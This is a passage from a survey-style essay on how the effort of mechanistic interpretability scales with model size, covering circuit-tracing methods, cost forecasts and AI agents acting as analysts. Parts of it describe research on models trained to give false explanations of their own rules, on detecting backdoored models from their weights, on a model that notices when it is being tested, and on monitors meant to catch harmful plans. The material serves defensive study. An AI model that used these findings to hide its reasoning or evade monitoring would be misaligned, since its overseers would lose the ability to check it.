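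The researchers began with direct logit attribution. Of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 layers supplied 80 per cent of the positive contributions to the right letter. When they replaced the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs on a second question, the model usually gave the second question's answer.

Working backwards from there, they sketched the mechanism:

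1. "Content gatherer" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the right answer and bring back information about it.
2. "Correct letter" heads use this information in their queries, so they attend to the letter in front of that answer.
3. The same heads copy the letter, which raises its score.

The methods for locating components therefore worked at this size, but describing what the components compute was harder. The researchers could compress the correct letter heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and these dimensions seemed to represent "first item", "second item" and so on. They apparently also hold some information about the particular letters, because the compressed heads worked less well with other labels. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss.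 With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and the model itself did poorly.

Other results were also unclear. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched, possibly because of self-repair or because later components weaken scores that are too strong. The team didn't look inside the MLP layers and described the work as very labour-intensive.

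These results don't show that Chinchilla's size made it hard to analyse. Descriptions of small networks, such as the account of the neurons that check logical formulas, are also often only partly right. Isolating the effect of size would require repeating the same analysis on models of several sizes.

### Do single units become harder to understand?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared the interpretability of nine image-recognition models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They thought larger models might be easier to understand, since a network with more units has less need to store several features in each one.

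Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. They were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and their accuracy hardly depended on model size. Training the model on 400 million images instead of about one million made no clear difference. Participants did slightly worse on the newest models than on GoogLeNet, the oldest.

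The score of 80 per cent makes the units look easier to understand than they are, because the new images were the most extreme examples available. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme images, performance fell sharply. Participants had learned what activates a unit most, but not how it behaves in general.

A larger model has more units to analyse, even if each one is equally easy to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. The test also covers only what activates a unit, not how units work together.

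### The same task in small and large models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, compared whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including indirect object identification and completing a range of years. For each model, they searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

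Larger models tended to have larger circuits, but the types of attention head and the overall algorithm were usually the same. The algorithm also tended to stay the same during further training, even when different heads took over parts of it. An analyst who has explained a small model's circuit may therefore only need to identify which heads perform the same functions in a larger one.

Nearly all the models could do these tasks, so the result may not apply to abilities that appear only in large models. The team's gradient-based method needs the same number of passes through a model of any size, but each pass takes more computation in a larger model, so they left the 6.9-billion and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search.

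### Tracing one prompt at a time

Researchers at Anthropic took a different approach, explaining how a model responds to a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a wide network that imitates all the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones.
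2. Run the model on a prompt. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values for that prompt, and add "error nodes" to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Delete the weakest features and connections, then group features with similar meanings by hand.

Because the attention patterns and scales are fixed, the contribution of feature s to a later feature t is simply

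$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of s and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. If s has an activity of 4 and the connection has a strength of 0.5, s adds 2 to the input of t. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the steps from the prompt to the answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

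Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, each circuit took a few hours to understand, even for prompts of only tens of words.

A major gap in the graphs is that they show what attention heads copied but not why the heads attended where they did. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", the graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show the match between the two "Aunts", which is the main step in an induction head.

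Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph did not show how Haiku identified the correct answer. The older, slower analysis of Chinchilla recovered a step on this task that the newer method leaves out.

Some methods of analysis also need more computation for larger models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor would take about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. That is about 18 times as much computation for a model 4.5 times as large, partly because they assumed more features and more training text for the larger model. But researchers need to do this training only once per model.

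Larger transcoders also tend to have narrower features, so researchers have more features to group. In one set of twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all twelve.

### Cheaper graphs in 2026

Two months after publishing the method, Anthropic (2025) released tools for applying it to open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of neural networks, lists versions for models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Computing a graph now takes a few seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

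Interpreting the graph takes longer, usually one to two hours according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026). In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, they gave the job to a language model, which reads a short description of each feature and sorts the features into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a dense one. On 15 graphs that people had already labelled, the model's groups were about as easy to interpret as the human ones.

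Patel and colleagues then tried 100 questions like the one about Dallas. In 97 of them, the language model found a group for the middle step, such as Texas. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely.

The automated labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic. The program also ignores the features' connections, layers and positions. When Patel and colleagues used it on 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, a second language model picked ten graphs for people to review, and two were interesting. All these experiments used a model with 2 billion parameters. For a 4-billion-parameter model that also handles images, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relied on human experts to work out the final circuit.

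Automation therefore removes much of the labour, at least for simple questions, but it can't recover information that the graph never contained.

### Does the type of attention matter more than size?

In standard attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which each head has its own queries but shares keys and values with other heads. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens while generating text, so sharing them saves memory.

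With h query heads and n sets of keys and values, each set serves r = h/n heads. If the heads are numbered from 0, head i computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r\rfloor}$$

where d is the size of a head and the half-brackets mean rounding down. With 12 heads and two sets, heads 0 to 5 share the first set and heads 6 to 11 share the second.

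*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the type of attention a model uses affects its circuits more than parameter count does. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were indirect object identification, completing repeated sequences of random tokens, and recalling simple facts. For each task, Venkatesh ablated attention heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to do 80 per cent of the possible damage.

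| Model | Query heads per layer | Key-value sets per layer | Names | Repeated sequences | Shared facts | Facts each model knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 5 | Over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 16 | 16 | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

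At about 1.4 billion parameters, breaking recall of the shared facts (those that all three models in a family knew) took 50 ablations in Pythia and 1 in Qwen2.5. For repeated sequences, it took 22 in Pythia and 6 in Qwen2.5. The gap was much smaller for names, which took 2 in Pythia and 1 in Qwen2.5.

Pythia's most important heads also changed between the two sets of facts, while Qwen2.5's stayed the same. Venkatesh concludes that large commercial models may be easier to analyse than people assume, because most of them share keys and values in some way.

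The results count against a simple rule that larger models have more spread-out circuits. Within Pythia, the number of ablations rose with model size for repeated sequences (excluding the smallest model, which couldn't do the task), fell for the facts each model knew, and showed no consistent trend for names.

The evidence that grouped-query attention is the cause is much weaker. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers, and training methods. In the fact-recall test, the Pythia models completed sentences while the Qwen2.5 models answered questions, and the shared set had 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5.

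A single ablation can also remove more from a Qwen2.5 model. Removing one set of keys and values from the 1.5-billion-parameter version disables six of a layer's 12 heads. If those heads back one another up, the ablation disables the backups too, but an analyst may still have to explain each head.

The count also doesn't measure the size of a circuit, because a low count may just mean that the circuit has little redundancy, as with the AND and OR gates described earlier. Such a circuit could still have many heads to explain.

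Another reason for doubt is that in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. All later layers depend on that one, so damaging it could disrupt many tasks without showing where the model stores facts or compares names. As a control, Venkatesh ablated random heads in middle layers, which did no damage. This shows that the model can do without some heads, but a better control would be to check whether ablating the first-layer head also ruins predictions on unrelated text.

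The paper also reports its evidence inconsistently. In the text, the number of ablations for facts falls suddenly from eight to one between the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, but in the table it is one for both. One passage attributes a 97.2 per cent fall in accuracy to removing one set of keys and values, while another attributes the same fall to removing every head in the first layer. If the second description is correct, the result shows only that the model needs its first attention layer.

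Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, gives both standard and grouped-query attention 6 out of 10 for interpretability. These scores do little to settle the question, because one person assigned them and they mainly reflect which tools are available. Venkatesh suggests a better test: training matched models with and without grouped-query attention.

### Hidden rules in 720 models of the same size

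Larger models usually learn more complicated behaviour, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of the task. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues kept the size fixed in *Pando* (2026) by fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model 720 times, each time to answer yes or no according to a different decision tree.

Each input had ten fields, such as the price and colour of a car. A tree of depth d used d of these fields. One tree of depth three led to "yes" if oversight was low, logging was off and the risk score was above 70. Increasing the depth from one to four raises the number of tests in a tree from one to 15, because different branches can use different thresholds.

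The auditors were language models. One saw ten of the fine-tuned model's answers, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and wrote down a rule. Another used that rule to predict the model's answers to 90 other inputs. When the fine-tuned models had no training in explaining themselves, the auditors' accuracy was as follows:

| Information | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
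| Answers only | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% |
| Answers and RelP | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% |
| Answers and sparse autoencoder | 94.1% | 81.3% | 65.9% | 58.0% |
| Answers and circuit tracing | 92.3% | 79.2% | 65.0% | 57.2% |

RelP, the refinement of attribution patching mentioned earlier, helped most. It and a simpler gradient method raised average accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. An AI research agent then tried 78 variations over about 25 hours and gained only another one or two points.

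If the model had learned to explain its real rule, asking it to explain itself worked better than any tool, with an average accuracy of 82 per cent. If it had learned to give a false explanation, asking lowered accuracy to 73 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the answers alone. RelP still raised accuracy to 79 per cent.

The gradient methods helped because their scores depended mainly on whether the model used a field in its decision, while most of the other tools' scores depended more on which field it was. At depth four, RelP made the auditors much better at naming the relevant fields, but they still couldn't recover the exact thresholds.

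The auditors' accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to about 60 per cent, although the model's size didn't change. Part of this fall occurred because ten answers can't cover all 16 possible paths through a tree of depth four. Internal access should have helped most where the answers left the rule uncertain, but it added less than four percentage points at depth four.

The test may have been unusually hard for circuit tracing because Zhong and colleagues changed only the query and value matrices during fine-tuning, and attribution graphs don't explain how queries determine where a head attends. Rules learned in fine-tuning may also work differently from behaviour learned in the original training.

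### Which toy-model factors have researchers tested at scale?

Researchers have studied redundancy at the largest scale, in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They have removed layer normalisation from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. *Pando* tested the effect of a rule's complexity at 2 billion parameters, but it measured how well auditors predicted answers rather than how fully they explained the mechanism.

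Evidence on superposition is less direct. Sparse training reduces it but has so far worked only for fairly small models. Transcoders work on much larger models but leave the superposition in place, so they can't show how much easier those models would be to analyse without it.

Nobody appears to have varied the number of layers and the number of heads separately in a large language model. Comparing models within a family doesn't separate their effects, because the two grow together. From Pythia-160M to Pythia-6.9B, both the number of layers and the number of heads per layer rise from 12 to 32. The number of paths through attention heads alone rises from about 23 trillion to about 4 × 10⁴⁸.

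## Can the effort needed for frontier systems be forecast?

Frontier systems are the most capable AI models of their time. To forecast the work of reverse-engineering one, researchers would have to decide when the job counts as finished, choose a measure of difficulty, find out how difficulty grows with the size of a network, and put a price on each unit of work. The simplest forecast treats effort as growing with some power, α, of size:

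$$\text{cost} = p\,E_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $E_0$ is the number of person-years it took to reverse-engineer a small network with $N_0$ parameters, N is the size of the frontier system, and p is the price of a person-year. Researchers can estimate p and have a few rough figures for $E_0$, but they know almost nothing about α.

### The price of understanding one image classifier

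In 2020 AI safety researcher Daniel Filan proposed that, before deploying a system, developers should understand it well enough to tell whether it could cause human extinction and might try to. He wanted a nearly complete account of the network's main subsystems and how they combine, but not of what every neuron does. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this looked like far too much work, and the two tried in an online discussion to estimate how much it would take.

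Shah put the cost of training an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at about $50. By then, researchers had spent around ten person-years trying to understand one such classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, that comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training.

He then listed reasons why the ratio might be too high. He thought that counting the time of the people who train the network and counting the trial runs needed to choose the training settings would each lower it by at most a factor of two. Counting data collection might lower it by a factor of ten. Together these corrections would bring the ratio down to 1,250. On the other hand, the researchers had not finished. Shah thought they were "maybe getting close" to a mechanistic understanding of the classifier.

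Filan objected that the first attempt teaches researchers what to look for, so the next should take less effort, and Shah agreed. They disagreed more about how effort would grow with network size. Shah argued that it would grow in proportion to size at best, if the network divided neatly into modules. He thought faster growth was more likely, because people would struggle to identify the modules and small errors in describing them could hide problems. Filan was researching ways to make networks modular and thought the work was going reasonably well. He suggested that if a module didn't quite match its description, developers could retrain it until it did. He also expected planning to involve neater mathematics than image recognition does.

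To compare the two kinds of cost, Filan used a published scaling law for language models. It related the loss to the number of parameters, N, and to the cost of training, C. Setting the two relationships equal gives

$$C^{-0.05} \propto N^{-0.08} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C \propto N^{1.6}$$

By this estimate, which both men treated as rough, a model with 1,000 times as many parameters costs about 63,000 times as much to train. If understanding it took 1,000 times as much effort, Shah's ratio of 50,000 would fall to about 790. If effort grew with the square of the number of parameters, the ratio would rise to about 790,000. The starting ratio therefore can't show whether understanding will ever become affordable, because that depends on how effort grows with model size.

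### From 432 parameters to a trillion

The Alignment Research Center has not fully explained its 432-parameter network. Suppose that finishing the job would take one person-year, at Shah's price of $250,000. Extending that to a model with a trillion parameters gives:

| Power of size (α) | Growth in effort | Cost | Halvings in price to cancel the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48,000 | $12 billion | 16 |
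| 1 | 2.3 billion | $580 trillion | 31 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | $2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 47 |

A large company could afford the first cost, but the second is several times the world's yearly economic output. One person-year is only a guess, but making it ten times larger would raise each cost only tenfold, while raising α from 0.5 to 1 raises the cost 48,000-fold.

Two networks of different sizes would be enough to calculate α, if researchers had explained both to the same standard and recorded their hours:

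$$\alpha = \frac{\log(E_2/E_1)}{\log(N_2/N_1)}$$

The Alignment Research Center has more or less explained networks with 10 and 32 parameters. Even with good records, these sizes are too close together for a reliable forecast. A twofold error in the hours for either network would shift α by 0.6 and change the forecast for a trillion parameters by a factor of about 380,000. The failure at 432 parameters shows only that explaining a network of that size takes more effort than anyone has yet put in.

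Combining results from different studies doesn't help forecast the effort, because the researchers were trying to do different things. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn needed about 24 hours for each of Casper's small networks, whereas Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours for a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that covered only one prompt. The difference in hours is therefore not evidence that larger networks are easier to explain.

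Parameter count may also be the wrong measure of size. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied a network with 20,486 weights that plays a version of the video game Breakout. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had written the weights directly, without training. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra the network, along with the game's rules and source code, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Opus finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

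This network is 47 times the size of the one the Alignment Research Center couldn't explain. It was easy to read because Astra had first designed a strategy (predict where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and then translated it into weights, only 815 of which were nonzero. The same models had more trouble with trained networks. On three new games, Astra could work out from the input weights where things were on the board, but it mostly missed how the games worked, such as which action did what.

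The local learning coefficient might be a better choice for N, if it turned out to predict analysts' hours.

### Paying by the behaviour

Another approach is to count the behaviours that need explaining and multiply by the cost of each. If an analyst took two hours to interpret each attribution graph, the map of steps from a prompt to an answer, a million prompts would take about 1,000 person-years and cost $250 million. If a language model did the labelling, at the 5 to 60 cents per graph that Patel and colleagues reported, that step would cost between $50,000 and $600,000.

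The effort needed for each graph is therefore fairly easy to forecast, but the number of graphs isn't, because nobody knows how many prompts would cover what a frontier model can do, or how much of the explanation for one prompt applies to the next. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their graphs. At that rate, a million graphs might leave 750,000 prompts unexplained.

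The total effort would be lower if work on one behaviour reduced the work needed for the next. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) tested whether this happens when finding circuits. Programs such as ACDC start from scratch for every behaviour. Khadka instead used reinforcement learning to train a single program to remove connections from GPT-2 Small while preserving its behaviour. Khadka trained the program on 12 versions of three tasks, including indirect object identification, then applied it to seven behaviours that were not used in training.

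It found circuits for all seven without further training, although four were less than 90 per cent faithful. For the six behaviours where earlier researchers had named the important components, its circuits contained nearly all of those components. Brief extra training made the circuits smaller and usually more faithful.

The savings were less impressive. Training the program took about 600,000 runs of GPT-2, and each search took another 2,500. In Khadka's tests, ACDC averaged about 8,300 runs per behaviour and found smaller circuits on nine of ten. The learned program would have to search about 100 behaviours before it needed fewer total runs than ACDC. With the extra training, which takes about 40,000 runs per behaviour, it would always need more.

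Khadka had to narrow the search to 3,000 of GPT-2's roughly 32,000 connections before the program could start. Khadka left out the induction task because that task needed about 16,000 connections. Larger models have many more connections. The program also finds only the circuits, and a person or another program still has to explain them.

### AI agents as analysts

Explaining the parts of a circuit has usually taken the most skilled labour. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can do it, using 84 small transformers. Other researchers had compiled these from short programs, so their algorithms were known, and had then retrained them to make the weights look more natural. Each agent received a circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it recorded some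 observations, proposed a function, and designed an intervention to test the proposal. If the test failed, it could propose another function, up to three in all.

| Model | Right type of component | Quality of description | Right task | Code that ran | Cost per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 46% | 63% | 52% | $0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 58% | 75% | 93% | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 59% | 83% | 80% | $0.40 |
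| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 25% | 62% | Not priced |

The scores for component type look better than they are, because there were only five types and an agent that always chose the most common type would have been right 44 per cent of the time. The circuits were also tiny, averaging about two components each.

The three strongest models usually proposed functions that fitted their observations, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 designed weaker experiments but wrote reliable code for them. When Khan and colleagues gave Claude the same materials without the fixed procedure, it identified the task just as often but carried out a causal intervention in only 15 of 31 cases. In four cases, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

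In a harder trial, the agents had to explain a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong. One agent's tests of an attention head show how agents can deal with redundancy. The agent first proposed that the head was the main carrier of the third number, but ablating it did no damage. It then proposed that the head was a backup, ablated it together with the two main carriers, and found that accuracy fell further.

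Interpretability agents can look more capable than they are when they are scored on agreement with published explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that people had already explained. The agent did fairly well, but so did the same model when it received a fixed set of results and answered in one go. When asked about the circuit for indirect object identification, Claude could also list the heads and their functions from memory.

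When Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results, Claude's accuracy fell sharply once noise made up more than about 70 per cent of the mixture, so it was not relying on memory alone. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 passages of ordinary text it gave the previous token the most attention only 42 per cent of the time.

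Newer agents do more of the research themselves. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can search 131,072 sparse autoencoder features for the one that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agents, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, scored 66 and 65 overall, against 86 for features chosen by experts. Agents were almost as good as the experts at finding a feature that responds to the concept and not to similar text (93 against 99, at best). They were much worse at finding one that makes the model write about the concept when a researcher strengthens it (31 against 58).

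*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents, based on Claude Opus 4.7, that propose a mechanism, run the experiments and check the results, though people still choose the research goals. In Pythia-1B, the agents found an attention head that helps the model report what someone else believes. Ablating it reduced accuracy on questions about other people's beliefs from 86 to 34 per cent and barely affected the model's predictions on ordinary text.

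### How quickly are agents improving?

The clearest evidence of rapid progress comes from repairing networks. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) used 42 trained networks with 1 million to 230 million parameters. An AI agent planted two or three bugs in each, for example by shuffling the order in which one layer reads another's outputs. A second agent had 25 minutes and 50 runs of the network to restore the network's performance by editing the weights. It could not retrain the network, and nobody told it that anything was wrong.

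GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, recovered 80 per cent of the lost performance on average. It solved 30 or 31 of the 42 problems. A problem counted as solved if the model recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance. No model released before September had solved more than one problem. On a subset of nine problems, giving Gemini 4 Neon two hours instead of 25 minutes raised its average recovery from 25 to 83 per cent. Each attempt cost about $2.50.

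Fixing one bug usually recovered less than a fifth of the loss, because the other bugs still hurt performance. The agents often fixed a bug, then undid the fix because the score had hardly changed. Analysts who ablate one component at a time can make a similar mistake when components depend on one another.

These repairs require some understanding of what the damaged layers should do. But an agent can put a layer's connections back in order without knowing what algorithm the layer carries out, so a high score doesn't show that the agent could explain the network.

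There is also little evidence yet that agents benefit from interpretability tools built for people. Barez and colleagues report that current tools, including activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity), give agents no clear advantage over studying behaviour alone.

### How far can cheaper labour go?

Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher-day on each circuit they explained by hand. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, a working day costs about $1,000, which is 570 times what Khan and colleagues paid for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to analyse a circuit. This comparison is only a rough guide to the saving, because the circuits are not equally difficult and Claude's explanations contained many errors, but it suggests that the price of some interpretability work could fall a thousandfold.

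Making labour 1,000 times cheaper would change the forecast less than the uncertainty in α does. Between 432 parameters and a trillion, it has the same effect as lowering α by 0.32, and the plausible values of α differ by far more than that. If the price of labour halved every six months, it would take about 8 years to cancel the growth in effort over that range when α is 0.5, 16 years when it is 1, and 23 years when it is 1.5.

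The need to check the agents' work limits the saving further. If people had to check even 1 per cent of the work by hand, at today's speed, the total effort could fall at most a hundredfold. Whether agents make reverse-engineering practical may therefore depend more on whether a computer can check their explanations than on how easily they produce them.

### The comparison with software verification

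In formal verification, engineers state a property that a program should have, such as never crashing with a memory error, and write a proof that a computer checks line by line. The work used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written formal verification proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. If AI can take over this kind of expert labour, it might also take over reverse-engineering, because both jobs involve working through a large system in detail and reaching conclusions that cover untested inputs.

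The comparison fails at the start of the work because proving a stated property of a known program is a narrower job than finding out what an unknown one does. A program has source code that people wrote and divided into functions, and an engineer can usually say what each function should do. An analyst studying a trained network has to discover both the parts and their purposes.

Claims about how a model works are harder to check automatically than formal proofs. When an agent writes a faulty proof, a proof checker rejects it immediately, and the agent can try again thousands of times with little effort. No program can check in the same way whether an attention head carries the third number. Compact proofs come closest, but small errors can add up and make their guarantees useless.

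Engineers can also change a program to make it easier to verify, and Claude sometimes fixed bugs in the libraries before proving anything. Somani altered a network in the same way, but a proof about the altered network doesn't cover the original. The new software proofs cover only limited properties. One set, for example, rules out memory errors in certain test programs for inputs up to a fixed size. A network's developers might likewise prove something useful about it long before anyone could explain the whole network.

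### Forecasts with dates

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set the earliest prominent target in 2025, when he wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. This was a goal, not a prediction, and detecting a problem requires much less than explaining a whole network.

Early results on detection are mixed. Goworek and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small language models, some of which an attacker had poisoned to misbehave when their input contained a secret trigger. Astra picked out a model poisoned during its original training in all ten attempts, and one poisoned afterwards in seven out of ten. It never found the trigger or described the bad behaviour. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude identified three out of four Atari games from the weights of networks trained to play them. It used the parts of the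 input with the largest weights and the actions that the network distinguished, from which it could work out what the networks were for but not how they worked.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his team, gives a later date. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration in AI, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work. In the scenario, mechanistic interpretability does not clearly outperform watching how AI systems behave until 2035. Researchers can then often tell whether an AI is lying and sometimes trace what led to a decision.

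In July 2026, an online critic argued that this was much too late. In the same scenario, AI has replaced so much human labour by 2033 that only half of citizens have jobs, and the critic expected AI systems that capable to have transformed interpretability well before then. The field was also young and growing fast, and most of its progress had come in the previous three years. The critic expected growth in human effort alone to produce 1.5 to 6 times as much progress in the next three years as in the field's whole history, and 4 to 80 times as much with help from AI.

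One respondent accepted part of this, and thought that methods based on a model's internals were "a bit useful" in mid-2026 and, if events followed the scenario, would be modestly useful in 2029 and very useful in 2035. The scenario therefore probably understated how useful these methods would be by then, though the respondent was less optimistic than the critic. Both had in mind a broad range of methods for studying a model's internals, and the respondent doubted that much of the useful work would be mechanistic interpretability.

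The critic's multiples describe the speed of progress, but a date also depends on how much work remains. If the field has done 1 per cent of the work, a further 80 times as much progress would bring it to 81 per cent. If it has done a millionth, the same multiple would leave almost all the work undone. Because α is so uncertain, we cannot tell which case is closer to the truth for complete reverse-engineering.

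Another forecaster estimated when interpretability research itself would be automated. The forecaster assumed that AI systems will be able to do open-ended research once they can complete tasks that take a person somewhere between 40 and 1,000 hours, and that the length of task they can complete doubles every 100 to 250 days. Going from 40 hours to 1,000 takes 4.6 doublings, which would take between 15 months and just over three years, depending on the doubling time. The forecaster gave a two-in-three chance that automation would arrive between 2027 and 2030.

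The argument relies on finding many tasks that take a lot of computation to solve by observing a model's behaviour but whose answers take little computation to check, such as predicting which training examples would improve a model most. Agents could then compete to invent methods that solve them faster. Even if this worked, the forecaster gave only a 5 per cent chance that it would lead to complete decompilation of networks. The most likely outcome, at 35 per cent, was a partial explanation that performs about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

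By that standard, the small model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* may already be close, since its essential pieces alone perform as well as the full model did after about a tenth of its training. But most of those pieces remain unexplained, so a method could reach the outcome the forecaster considers most likely and still leave people a lot of work.

### What changes when the aim is practical

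Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from seeking complete explanations, which changes what there is to forecast. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, trying the simplest methods first, and developing more complicated ones only if those fail. The simple methods include prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, and steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activity.

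Nanda supports this with Anthropic's study of a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested. Simple steering worked better there than more complex methods. The effort such a project takes depends on how hard the safety problem is and how good the existing methods are. It may hardly depend on how many circuits the model contains, so the forecast no longer needs α, at least in the form used above.

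A practical aim still needs a definition of success. In Rob Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview, Nanda suggested that detecting 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using, 90 per cent of the time, would be useful alongside other safeguards. The chance of detecting any particular concept would then be about 81 per cent. If a harmful plan involved three concepts, each detected independently, a monitor would detect at least one of them 99 per cent of the time, but all three only 53 per cent of the time. A tool good enough to raise an alarm could therefore be too weak to explain what the model was planning.

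*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal of fully understanding how networks work. It cites progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, including work on sparse models, and argues that mechanistic understanding makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to choosing research by its expected use, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. If the commenter is right, practical value will be hardest to forecast for the most important research.

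One advantage of practical goals for forecasters is that researchers can test progress repeatedly. Faro and colleagues could compare models released only weeks apart because every agent had the same networks, time limit and definition of a repair. If they planted similar bugs in networks of several sizes and recorded how long agents took to fix them, they could estimate a scaling exponent for repair. Estimating an exponent for explanation would take the same experiment and a reliable way to grade the explanations.
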